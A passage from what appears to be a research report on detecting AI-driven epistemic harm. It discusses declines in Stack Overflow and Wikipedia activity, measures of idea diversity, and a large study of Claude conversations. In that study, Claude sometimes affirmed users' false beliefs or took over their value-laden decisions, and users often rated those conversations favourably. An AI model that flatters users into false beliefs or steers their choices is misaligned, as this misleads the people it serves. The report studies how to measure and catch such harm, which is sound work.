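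The rise in difficulty may also be smaller than the AI ratings suggest. Four people rated 324 questions, but Han and colleagues checked the AI model only against the 124 on which all four agreed, which left out the questions that people found hardest to classify. A mechanical measure of the complexity of the code in each question rose by only about 5% relative to its earlier trend, across the 13 languages for which they could calculate it.

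They also report that easy questions disappeared mainly from topics with many earlier posts, which gave AI models plenty of text to learn from. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The weekly trend in the share of basic questions worsened by 0.13 percentage points in popular topics and 0.11 points in rare ones, and only the change in popular topics was statistically significant. The two changes are nearly the same size, and rare topics have so few questions that a real change would be difficult to detect. Languages with more earlier questions also tended to decline faster, which is a better sign that AI is replacing the forum.

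### What a fall in questions could mean

Losing most of the basic questions may do little harm to general knowledge, because after fifteen years Stack Overflow already had good answers to many of them. Outright duplicates made up 3% of posts, according to an estimate cited by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, so they can explain only a small part of the fall. But questions that aren't duplicates can also add little to general knowledge.

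As with any test of the MIT model, the fall in questions could also mean that programmers are learning less or just sharing less. A count of questions can't tell us which explanation is right, so a monitor needs other measurements.

| Why people ask fewer questions | New problems solved in public | Experts answering hard questions | Unaided performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stop asking what the forum has already answered | Steady | Steady | Steady |
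| They keep learning but share privately | Falls | Falls | Steady |
| They let AI solve problems and learn less | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The most useful measure to add would be the number of new problems solved in public. Researchers would search earlier posts for a close match to each question, and count the question only if they found none and somebody had answered it correctly. Suppose a forum used to get 1,000 questions a week, of which 300 were new and 200 of those were answered correctly. Now it gets 300 a week, of which 240 are new and 160 of those are answered correctly. The number of questions has fallen by 70%, but the number of new problems solved has fallen by only 20%.

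New software allows an even simpler version, because nobody can have explained a program's errors before the program existed. Researchers could count how many common errors have a public explanation three months after each major release, and compare that with releases before 2022. People still discuss new tools in public. Han and colleagues found that the share of questions labelled as about OpenAI's programming interface rose almost nineteenfold, from 0.008% to 0.150%.

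The number of experts who still answer hard questions on a forum would be a useful check, because they would be the hardest users to replace. Counting experts would be better than counting answers, since a few enthusiasts could keep the number of answers up for years and then retire.

None of this would distinguish private sharing from reduced learning, which would require testing programmers' unaided performance. Either way, the solution is immediately missing from the public record for other programmers. But the loss is easier to reverse if the programmers who stopped publishing still understand their problems, because they could quickly start again given a reason.

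*Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) gets closer to the second explanation by following the same people's work and public conversations. It tracked about 38,000 freelance developers from 2019 to 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Until mid-2022, developers commented on and reviewed other people's work more in the quarters when they produced more themselves. That link then weakened by about 44%. Among 237 surveyed developers, it weakened around the time each said they had adopted AI. The link weakened more for asking for information and troubleshooting than for making new contacts, which fits the idea that AI was answering the simpler requests.

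A weaker link between output and participation doesn't necessarily mean that developers are talking less. The link could also weaken if AI doubled someone's output while she commented as often as before. The developers may also have moved their conversations to private channels such as Slack. Still, tracking output and participation together would help a monitor tell whether a programmer who no longer comments is still working.

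### Fewer people read Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation reported that people viewed 8% fewer Wikipedia pages between March and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. Pew Research Center puts average human traffic over the past decade at about 508 million views a day. The Foundation blames generative AI and social media, and especially search engines that answer questions directly, often with information from Wikipedia.

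Bots (automated programs) make these figures less certain than they look. FlowingData (2025) reports that the 8% fall emerged after the Foundation investigated a surge of apparently human traffic from Brazil and improved its bot detection. If the new filter removed types of bots that the 2024 figures still included, part of the fall came from better detection. Bots also viewed more than 88 billion pages in 2025, nearly half as many as people view in an average year, so even a small error in separating bots from people could noticeably change the count of human views.

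The outside analytics company Similarweb also estimates that visits to Wikipedia fell 23% between 2022 and 2025, or about 8% a year, according to a writer in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. The writer doubts that AI summaries are the main cause and suspects a generational change.

Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, tried to isolate ChatGPT's part in this. Their team includes Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, who helped develop the MIT model. They gave GPT-3.5 the titles of 2,206 recent, popular articles and asked it to write an encyclopedia entry for each. If people were replacing Wikipedia with ChatGPT, views should have fallen more for the articles ChatGPT could imitate well. In the first six months after they were created, those articles did lose about 29,000 views a month each relative to the others.

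The decline was only relative. After allowing for differences such as length, traffic to the articles that ChatGPT could imitate barely changed after its release, while traffic to the others rose. Attributing this gap to ChatGPT assumes that traffic to both groups would otherwise have risen equally, which is doubtful. GPT-3.5 was trained on text up to September 2021, so the articles it imitated badly probably included many about later events, and interest in news rises and falls for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

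The Wikimedia Foundation is treating the decline as lasting, and its draft plan for 2026–27 calls it "a structural shift" (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026). According to a guide to the plan in The Signpost, one target is to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December. For a target like this to trigger action, the Foundation would also need to state what it would do if it missed the target.

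Someone who reads a correct summary of Wikipedia in a search engine may know as much as someone who visits the site. But fewer visits could mean fewer future editors, since people generally read Wikipedia before they edit it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that contributors may react more slowly than readers. If so, readership would be a leading indicator for editing.

### Has editing fallen too?

The evidence on editing is inconclusive so far. Lyu and colleagues found slightly fewer edits to new articles that ChatGPT could imitate, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found little sign of an effect on edits or the number of editors across twelve language editions.

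*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) covers English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025. Activity peaked around 2007. By its figures, monthly edits to articles have since fallen by about 55% and the number of people making them by about 69%, so most of the decline cannot be due to chatbots. The exact percentages deserve caution because the dataset has a total of 18 billion edits, yet English Wikipedia passed its billionth edit only in 2021.

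Reeves and colleagues were mainly interested in the work behind the articles, such as settling disputes and writing rules. When ChatGPT appeared, edits to policy pages fell by 22% relative to article edits, and edits to discussions of policy fell by 25%, but there was no lasting change in the trend. This comparison cannot show whether AI reduced article editing, because article editing is the baseline. If ChatGPT had halved both article edits and policy edits, the study would have found no effect. Its result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the fall in human additions that Nettasinghe and Zhao inferred from their fitted model.

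A slower change may matter more. The share of active editors who took part in policy discussions each month fell from about 7% at the peak to 0.8% by June 2025, and the most active 1% of editors do a growing share of the work on articles. A monitor should directly count the people who know how to keep the encyclopedia accurate, because a steady total can hide a decline in their number, a kind of community-level masking.

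### Measuring the diversity of ideas

Shared knowledge could also suffer if people wrote as much as ever but increasingly wrote the same things. Researchers often measure this by the average distance between pairs of texts. Software turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and texts with nothing in common have a distance of about 1.

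For example, three pupils write about how to revive a town's high street, and a program scores each essay for how much it discusses parking and rents. Ann writes only about parking (1, 0), Ben only about rents (0, 1), and Cal about both (1, 1). Ann and Ben are 1 apart, and each is 0.29 from Cal, so the average distance is 0.53. All three then revise their essays with the same chatbot. At its suggestion, Ann adds rents and Ben adds parking, so Ann's scores become (2, 1) and Ben's (1, 2), while Cal's stay the same. Ann and Ben are now 0.2 apart, and each is 0.05 from Cal, so the average distance falls to 0.10.

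Diversity has fallen by four-fifths, yet two of the essays cover more than before and no idea has disappeared from the class. Whether this is a harm depends on what the essays are for. A council choosing between plans has lost little, because both ideas are still there, but a class that needed someone to think hard about parking and nothing else may have lost a lot. It helps to report the number of distinct ideas across all the essays along with the average distance.

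### Similar style or similar ideas?

The convergence that Denton and colleagues describe is partly of ideas and partly of expression. If every pupil's essay opens with the same polished sentence and then recommends something different, the class has lost only some variety of style. Losing variety of ideas, as when essays that sound nothing alike all recommend free parking, is much more worrying for a society that has to find new solutions.

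The average distance between texts usually mixes differences in wording with differences in meaning, because the numbers that represent a text reflect both. To separate them, researchers can have people who do not know whether AI helped write a text reduce it to a plain list of its claims, and then measure the distance between the lists. If the original texts have converged but the lists have not, only their style has converged.

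Python questions on Stack Overflow seem at first to be evidence against convergence, because they became spread more evenly across topics after ChatGPT's release. Han and colleagues sorted the questions into 50 topics. The ten most popular initially accounted for about 35% of questions and the ten rarest for about 8%. After the release, the popular topics lost share and the rare ones gained it. The researchers found no similar shift between 2019 and 2022.

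But the forum's questions became more varied because people left. Imagine a forum with 90 questions about loops and 10 about an obscure database. If people take 80 of the loop questions to a chatbot instead, 10 questions on each topic remain. The chance that two randomly chosen questions are on different topics rises from 18% to 50%, although nobody has asked anything new. A fairer measure would be the number of topics on which someone could still get a good answer.

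The same data can't rule out convergence in private either. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that relying on one or a few language models could narrow what people explore and draw attention to mainstream topics. Any such narrowing would occur among the people who had left the forum. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow (2026)* raises a related concern that those who remain may become increasingly expert and unrepresentative. A stronger test would give randomly chosen groups the same open problem, some with AI and some without, and compare their lists of ideas.

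### When the text is no longer human

All these measures rely on the assumption that people wrote the text. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers within about a week of ChatGPT's release, and English Wikipedia decided in March 2026 to block AI-generated content, but neither site can detect all of it. Undetected AI-written posts make the fall in human contributions look smaller than it is.

AI-written texts can also make people's views appear to converge. Suppose texts by people are 0.6 apart on average, texts by AI are 0.2 apart, and a text by a person is 0.5 from one by AI. If AI writes 30% of the texts, the overall average falls from 0.60 to 0.52, even though no person has changed their mind. Readers would still see a narrower range of text, which could itself be a harm, but the drop wouldn't show whether people's own thinking had narrowed. Deleting suspected AI posts helps only if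 the detection is good, and it may also remove posts by careful writers who happen to sound like a chatbot.

Text from before November 2022 is nearly free of this problem, which makes dated archives valuable. Han and colleagues used a copy of Stack Overflow made on 6 January 2026, which contains 60 million questions and answers going back to 2008. If researchers invent a better test of novelty or diversity in 2030, they can apply it to posts from 2015 and get a baseline that nobody measured at the time.

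Researchers will need copies of public text made at different dates, because people can edit an old post with AI without changing its original date. They should also keep the scoring software fixed, or rescore every year's text when it changes, so that an update doesn't look like a change in people's writing. Public archives still can't show what people asked in private or what they could have written alone. Since 2022, many questions that people once would have posted in public have gone to AI companies instead.

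## What can chatbot records show about people's beliefs and judgement?

The company that runs a chatbot has a record of each question people ask it. These records often show how the person reacted to the answer, which a forum archive rarely does. The company could use them to count how often its chatbot confirms a false belief or makes a moral decision for someone, and could notice within days if either became more common.

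### Counting without reading

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot tells people to leave their partners. Having staff read millions of private conversations would be slow and would seriously invade people's privacy, so the company gives the job to an AI model. The model acts as a classifier, labelling each conversation with its answer to the same question. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model describes each group without names or other personal details. Staff see only the descriptions and the counts. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic tool that works roughly this way. If the company asks the same question every week, it can track the rate over time.

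Privacy protections also limit what the company can discover. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how such summaries can leak private information, explains that the tool removes small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. A new kind of harm might therefore happen dozens of times before anyone saw a description of it. A classifier can count rarer events, but only if someone already knows what to look for.

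### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large count of this kind. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations with the consumer version of Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user meant harm. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 on several scales from "none" to "severe".

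Three of the scales measure "disempowerment potential", which is a conversation's potential to leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit their own values.

| Type of distortion | When the potential exists | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Actual distortion detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI could give the user false beliefs | The AI agrees that there is a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
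| Value judgement | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | Between the other two | None |
| Action | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | The user outsources decisions in many areas of life | About 0.017% | 0.018% |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives the figure for actions as 1 in 6,000.

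Potential disempowerment has to be counted separately from actual disempowerment because a conversation usually doesn't reveal what the user values. If a woman asks Claude to write a message ending her relationship and sends it unchanged, she has handed over an important action, but the message hasn't harmed her if it says what she wanted to say. Sharma and colleagues counted actual distortion only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret about an AI-written message with words like "it wasn't me". They think the resulting figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

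Moderate cases are much more common than severe ones. To describe the moderate and severe cases together, the researchers grouped about 7,200 conversations for reality distortion, 7,900 for value judgements and 13,200 for actions. Handing over actions is the rarest type among severe cases but apparently the most common when moderate cases are included.

The rates also depend heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with about 5% for healthcare and for society and culture, and less than 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if its relationship advice stayed the same, so a monitor should report each topic separately.

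In most cases of reality distortion, Claude agreed with something the user already believed or claimed too much certainty. It rarely invented facts, and users rarely tested what it told them. Asking a chatbot factual questions, the usual way to check its accuracy, would probably miss this problem because the same chatbot might answer correctly when the person asking is neutral.

These figures count occasions when epistemic harm might occur, not people whose abilities have declined. Someone can come away from one conversation with a false belief and still be able to judge the next claim. Sharma and colleagues also count deskilling only if people need the lost skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. Their method can't replace tests of unaided performance, but it can show where to look for people who have stopped using their own judgement.

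### How 1 in 1,300 becomes 76,000 a day

A rate of 0.076% sounds negligible, but Sharma and colleagues apply it to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

That volume is realistic. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. If each user had just one conversation a week, there would be about 170 million conversations a day. Claude's rate may not apply to ChatGPT, though, because the models behave differently and have different users.

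The total also doesn't show how many people are affected. The conversations could come from 76,000 people having one each, or from about 5,000 people having 15 each. The people in the second group would probably be in much more danger. The study looked at each conversation in isolation, so its results don't distinguish between these cases.

A large volume of conversations makes changes easy to detect. By the same formula as for colonoscopies, detecting a one-fifth rise in severe reality distortion potential takes about 570,000 conversations in each period. A large company could collect that many in a day, so detection would add almost no time to the timing condition, but working out what the change means is harder.

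### Did Claude become more harmful in 2025?

Sharma and colleagues also looked at how the rates changed over time. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but it stayed below 10%.

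The increase came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it continued gradually over several months, so the researchers doubt that the new models fully explain it. People also brought more personal topics to Claude over the year, but the rates rose within those topics too. Other possible explanations are that users had become more willing to confide in Claude, or that more vulnerable people had started rating conversations.

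Better models could even have produced an apparent rise in disempowerment potential by making fewer mistakes. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 40 have disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about mistakes. If a better model cuts the complaints to 200, users rate only 700 conversations. The share with disempowerment potential rises from 4% to 5.7%, though the number is still 40.

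The trend is therefore weak evidence that Claude became more harmful. A company could get much better evidence by taking a random sample of all conversations every week and keeping the counts after it deletes the text. It could also ask every new model the same set of questions. If the new model agreed with more false beliefs than the old one, the model would have changed. If it didn't but the weekly rate still rose, the cause would more likely be a change in who was using the chatbot or how.

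### How far to trust the classifier

The classifier's errors matter a lot when the event is rare. To check the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and was within one level on 96%.

That is respectable for such a subjective task, but 50 conversations are far too few to check a rate of 0.076%. In a million conversations, about 73,500 would pass the first filter, and the classifier would label 760 of them severe for reality distortion. If it wrongly gave that label to just 0.5% of the 73,500, about 370 of the 760 would be errors. The first filter also misses cases. When the researchers tested it on rated conversations, it removed about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential. They say their figures are not precise estimates.

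A constant error in the classifier distorts a trend less than it distorts a single figure. As with the software that scores public text, the company should therefore keep the classifier fixed, or run the old and new versions on the same conversations whenever the classifier changes.

Anthropic is also studying its own product, and it uses Claude to judge Claude's conversations. The company published results that make its product look bad, which counts in its favour, and the researchers released their prompts so that other companies could repeat the work. *Who's in Charge?* is also on the programme of ICML, a major machine-learning conference. But neither the reviewers nor the public can read the private conversations, so nobody outside the company can check whether the labels are right.

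### When users approve of the harm

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three types. The thumbs-up rate was also above average for conversations in which someone had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average for those in which someone had acted against their own values.

This makes sense if people give bad ratings only when they notice harm. A man who thinks his colleagues are conspiring against him is pleased when Claude agrees, and he has no reason to complain while he still believes it. But a man who sends a cruel message that Claude wrote may regret it within the hour. Satisfaction scores are therefore least useful for detecting harm that users don't notice, which is the harm that most needs independent monitoring. A company that relied on these scores could mistake a rise in false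 beliefs for an improvement.

The ratings don't prove that users like being misled, because each rating applies to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Some people may also want someone else to decide for them.

Companies may also build this preference into their chatbots, because they often train them with a preference model, which predicts the replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the best reply to each. The selected replies were about as likely to support disempowerment as the full set. The model therefore did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such replies, but selecting replies with it did little to reduce them either.

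### Do people's beliefs stay changed?

A conversation record ends when the user leaves. In experiments, researchers who contacted people again later have found that chatbots can change beliefs for weeks or months, but that much of the effect usually fades.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a larger loss. When its researchers contacted people again in September 2026, about 14% of the AI's original effect on attitudes remained, while the effect of human experts was no longer detectable. The AI had also persuaded more people to give real money to charity than professional canvassers had,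 but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that people's moral judgements moved in the direction the chatbot was pushing, and that the shift was at least as large two weeks later. But the study had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result was barely significant (p = 0.043) after the researchers had removed two outliers. This justifies running a larger study, but not concluding that moral views are especially easy to change.

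Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor initially corrected misconceptions better than a textbook passage did. Most of this advantage seemed to have gone after two months, but both groups were still more accurate than people who had received no correction. Persuasion by a chatbot is therefore not harmful in itself, and a monitor has to record whether beliefs became more or less accurate. Even an accurate belief is weak evidence of good judgement, because a person may have accepted a correction because the chatbot sounded sure, and would have accepted a mistake for the same reason.

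Most of these experiments involved one or two conversations, but many people talk to chatbots every day, so even an effect that fades can matter if the conversations continue. Suppose one conversation shifts a view by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 40% of the shift remains after a month. If the effects simply added up, one such conversation a month would eventually keep the view about 17 points from where it started, measured just after each conversation. One a week would keep it about 52 points away. Real effects probably don't add up this simply, because the tenth repetition of an argument is less persuasive than the first.

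### Surveying people afterwards

Researchers could find out more by linking conversation records to surveys of the same people. *Talk2AI* (2026) shows that this is practical on a small scale. Its participants discussed one topic with the same AI model for four weeks, and the researchers linked more than 30,000 turns of conversation to psychological profiles and to measures of persuasion from each session. But the researchers chose the topics, which included climate change and maths anxiety, so the data can't show what happens when people bring their own problems. Many studies don't follow people up at all. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), for example, acknowledges that it didn't check whether opinions stayed changed.

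A company could invite a random group of users to join a panel and answer a short survey every few months. With their consent, it would attach the classifier's labels for their conversations to their answers, so the survey team would not need to see the conversations. The company would ask what people believed, whether they had acted on the chatbot's advice and whether they regretted doing so. It would also test their judgement by having them evaluate an unfamiliar claim without AI. Because people often misjudge how much they rely on AI, usage figures should come from the chatbot records.

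Severe cases are so rare that the company would also have to recruit some of these users directly. Suppose 15% of people who have had such a conversation later act on a false belief, compared with 10% of similar users who haven't. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need about 680 people in each group. If only 5% of those invited agree, it would need to find 13,600 severe conversations. At Anthropic's rate, it would have to search about 18 million conversations to find them. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would reach 18 million in under five hours, but hardly anyone outside a large AI company could assemble such a sample.

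People who believe in a conspiracy may refuse to answer, and some of the people the company contacted would be in crisis, so the survey would need clinical support. The survey alone also couldn't show that the chatbot caused a belief, because someone who asks an AI to confirm a plot probably believes in it already. Answers from before the conversation would help. A better test would be to randomly give some users a version of the chatbot that questions doubtful claims more often, and then compare the later beliefs of everyone in the two groups, regardless of how the classifier had labelled their conversations.

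### What outside researchers can get today

The main public source is WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who used OpenAI's models for free in return for sharing their data. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), it includes the full text of the conversations, the user's country and state, and a scrambled version of their internet address. After removing some of the data, the study had 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses. That is about 1.4 conversations per address, so researchers can't follow most users over time. The study also excluded everything after August 2024 because the later data contain strange spikes in activity.

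WildChat's users are not typical either, as *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) points out. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested how much this matters by using WildChat to predict which of two OpenAI models would behave better in real use. The predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Public data can therefore give a rough idea of which problems are common, but are poorly suited to tracking a rate of 1 in 1,300.

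Access to company records is still rare. In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of Claude conversations. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, misuse and accuracy, but the researchers were otherwise free to publish findings it disliked. The Stanford group found that people handed Claude consequential tasks in over half of conversations, though in nearly three-quarters they set the direction themselves. Anthropic has published the combined data from each project.

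The outside researchers saw only categories and percentages, not the conversations, so they had no direct way to catch a badly worded question. They tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive, and has not yet decided how far to expand it. A voluntary scheme like this is valuable, but a company can end it at any time, including when the results start to look bad.

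European law may soon give researchers a right to some ChatGPT data. On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The extra duties that come with this status apply from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vetted researchers can then request data to study "systemic risks", which include risks to elections, public health and mental well-being, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The law does not list epistemic harm as such, so researchers would have to present it as one of the risks it does list.

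It is also unclear whether the right covers ordinary chats. The EU designated ChatGPT because it can search the web, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment, but nobody has tested this yet. Unvetted researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data, which presumably excludes nearly all private conversations. The designation also doesn't give researchers access to Anthropic's records.

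OpenAI has separately agreed to give four outside evaluators deep access to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators study whether the models follow their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards work, not what users come to believe. But the agreement shows that a company can let outsiders examine sensitive material when it wants to, or when political pressure is strong enough.

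## Which indicators are credible enough to act on, and who should act?

Even with full access to chatbot records, officials would have to decide when a worrying number justifies a response. If they dismiss every ambiguous result, they could act too late, as regulators did with asbestos, but reacting to every one will needlessly take useful tools away from people and make the public stop listening. Officials therefore need to know how much to trust each measurement.

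### Seven criteria

A credible indicator measures people while they work without AI, since good results with AI can hide a loss of skill. It also needs a baseline from before chatbots came into wide use. A hospital that first tests its doctors in 2027 can find out whether they get worse after that, but not how much skill they had already lost.

An indicator must be measured often enough to meet the timing condition. PISA usually tests students every three years, so a decline that starts just after one round can go undetected for three years, and confirming it with another round takes three more.

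The measurement should have a known link to harm, as the adenoma detection rate does to bowel cancer. Nobody has established such a link for the average distance between essays.

Attributing harm to AI is harder. Suppose a survey in 2030 finds that 18-year-olds are worse than 28-year-olds at judging a news story. They may be worse because they grew up with chatbots, or just because they are 18. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI's effects at different stages of life, warns that long-term monitoring can confuse age with generation. Testing a new group of 18-year-olds every year would avoid this, though phones and the pandemic would still be possible causes.

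People find ways to improve a number once money or reputation depends on it. Suppose a regulator fines hospitals whose endoscopists find too few adenomas without AI. Given the Polish detection rates for older and younger patients, a hospital could raise its rate by about four percentage points by increasing the share of over-60s in its sessions without AI from 60% to 80%, which would hide a real loss of the same size. Choosing the patients for these sessions at random would prevent this manipulation.

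The last criterion is independence from AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, points out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Epistemic harm is all three, so developers have little reason to measure it.

### How the candidates score

In the table, an indicator scores 2 if it meets a criterion, 1 if it partly meets it, and 0 if it doesn't. The scores are judgements, and someone else could reasonably change several of them by a point. Lead time is roughly the time between a change in the indicator and the harm becoming obvious in ordinary life.

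| Indicator | Without AI | Baseline | Frequent | Link to harm | Attribution | Hard to game | Independent | Expected lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning effort | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Possibly years | Less time can mean more efficient learning |
| Unaided tests in repeated trials | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | A year or more | Expensive, with few results from before AI |
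| Professional registries | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | A year or two, with pooled data | Few professions have one, and it fails where AI is always on |
| National surveys | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Little or none | Slow, with many other possible causes |
| Public contributions | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Possibly years | People may be learning as much but sharing less |
| Diversity of ideas | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Unknown | Unclear when convergence does harm |
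| Chatbot records | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Unknown, though changes in use show within days | Companies control them |

Adding up each row would be a mistake, because doing well on one criterion can't make up for failing another. National surveys get full marks on four of the seven criteria but would arrive too late to give an early warning. They are much better suited to showing how far a known problem has spread.

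Unaided tests have the best scores and should be the main grounds for action, along with registries in the few professions that have them. Learning effort is a weaker reason to act but a very good reason to investigate further. If pupils suddenly spend half as long on problems that a chatbot can do, a ministry could test a sample of them within weeks to find out whether they are learning less.

None of this covers shared knowledge, since programmers could all stay skilled but publish nothing. The most promising measure of shared knowledge is the number of new problems solved in public, though nobody has tried it yet. Falling diversity shouldn't trigger action by itself until researchers know when it does harm.

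Chatbot records score badly mainly because of who holds them. If outside researchers could draw their own random samples and check the labels, the scores for gaming and independence would rise without new science. The baseline score would stay at 0, because there are no chatbot records from before chatbots existed.

### When an alarm is more likely false than true

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously damaging a given skill, and that an indicator sounds an alarm 80% of the time when the damage is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. Among 1,000 such skills, AI would be damaging 100, and the indicator would catch 80 of them. It would also sound an alarm for 90 of the other 900. So 80 of the 170 alarms, or 47%, would be correct.

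A second indicator helps a lot if it is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Both would flag 64 of the 100 damaged skills and only 9 of the 900 healthy ones, so 88% of the skills flagged by both would be damaged. But officials who wait for both indicators would miss 36 of the damaged skills instead of 20.

One event often affects several indicators. The pandemic disrupted schools and lengthened hospital waiting lists, so it could have lowered both reading scores and detection rates. Suppose half of each indicator's false alarms come from events that set off both. Both would then sound for about 47 of the healthy skills instead of 9, and a double alarm would be true only 57% of the time, barely more often than a single alarm.

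Two indicators can also be wrong for the same reason if they share a method. If researchers use the same AI model to rate forum questions and chatbot conversations, an error in that model could distort both results. Officials should therefore look for pairs with different weaknesses. Phones might explain both teenagers' weaker reading and the drop in time they spend on maths problems, but would hardly explain why endoscopists with 28 years' experience find fewer adenomas.

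Watching more indicators produces more false alarms. If a government watched seven unrelated indicators and none of the harms were real, there would be a 52% chance that at least one gave a false alarm in any given round. The government should decide beforehand which combination of alarms justifies action. Otherwise, people will often be able to cite a false alarm as a reason to act.

These rates are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones for any indicator of epistemic harm. The results also depend heavily on the starting probability. If it is 2% instead of 10%, a single alarm is correct 14% of the time, and two independent alarms together are correct 57% of the time. If it is 30%, those figures are 77% and 96%. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore disagree about what an alarm means, even if they accept the same data.

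Researchers could estimate a proposed trigger's false-alarm rate fairly easily by running it on ten or twenty years of records from before ChatGPT's release and counting how often it went off, since ChatGPT can't have caused any of those alarms. For example, the average US eighth-grade reading score fell by 5 points between 2013 and 2019, so a trigger set at a 5-point fall over six years would have given a false alarm. Researchers can't yet estimate how often an indicator detects real damage in a similar way, because they don't have a set of confirmed cases to test it on.

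### Cheap measures deserve low triggers

Whether an alarm justifies a response depends on what the response costs. Suppose a measure costs C, and would prevent a loss worth L if the harm is real. If p is the probability that it is real, acting is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

The table applies this rule to three measures, with invented costs and the 10% starting probability.

| Measure | Cost as a share of the loss prevented | When it becomes worthwhile |
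|---|---|---|
| One lesson a week without AI | 5% | Now, before any alarm |
| Professionals do one task in five without AI | 30% | After one alarm (47%) |
| No AI in any school for two years | 70% | After two independent alarms (88%), but not if they share causes (57%) |

On these figures, a 10% risk already justifies the weekly lesson, so waiting for evidence before starting it would be a mistake. A general suspension of AI advice, like the one in the MIT model of knowledge collapse, would presumably need a higher trigger than any in the table.

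Reversible measures should have lower triggers because a mistake does less damage. If the alarm is false, the school can drop the weekly lesson, having lost a few dozen hours. A hospital that cancelled its AI contract and hired ten more radiologists would bear the expense for years.

The rule leaves out the option of waiting. If a better test is due in a year and the loss would still be easy to repair then, it makes sense to wait for the test before doing anything expensive. If the loss might become irreversible within that year, waiting could be worse than acting. This is another reason to prepare a response beforehand, since an office that can act within weeks can wait longer before it has to decide.

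A trigger should specify the indicator level that sets it off, the response, who is responsible and when the response ends. For example, a medical college might announce that endoscopists will do one procedure in five without AI if the unaided detection rate falls by two points for two years running, and falls further at clinics that use AI more. The rule would lapse after two years unless the rate was still low.

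### The case against acting early

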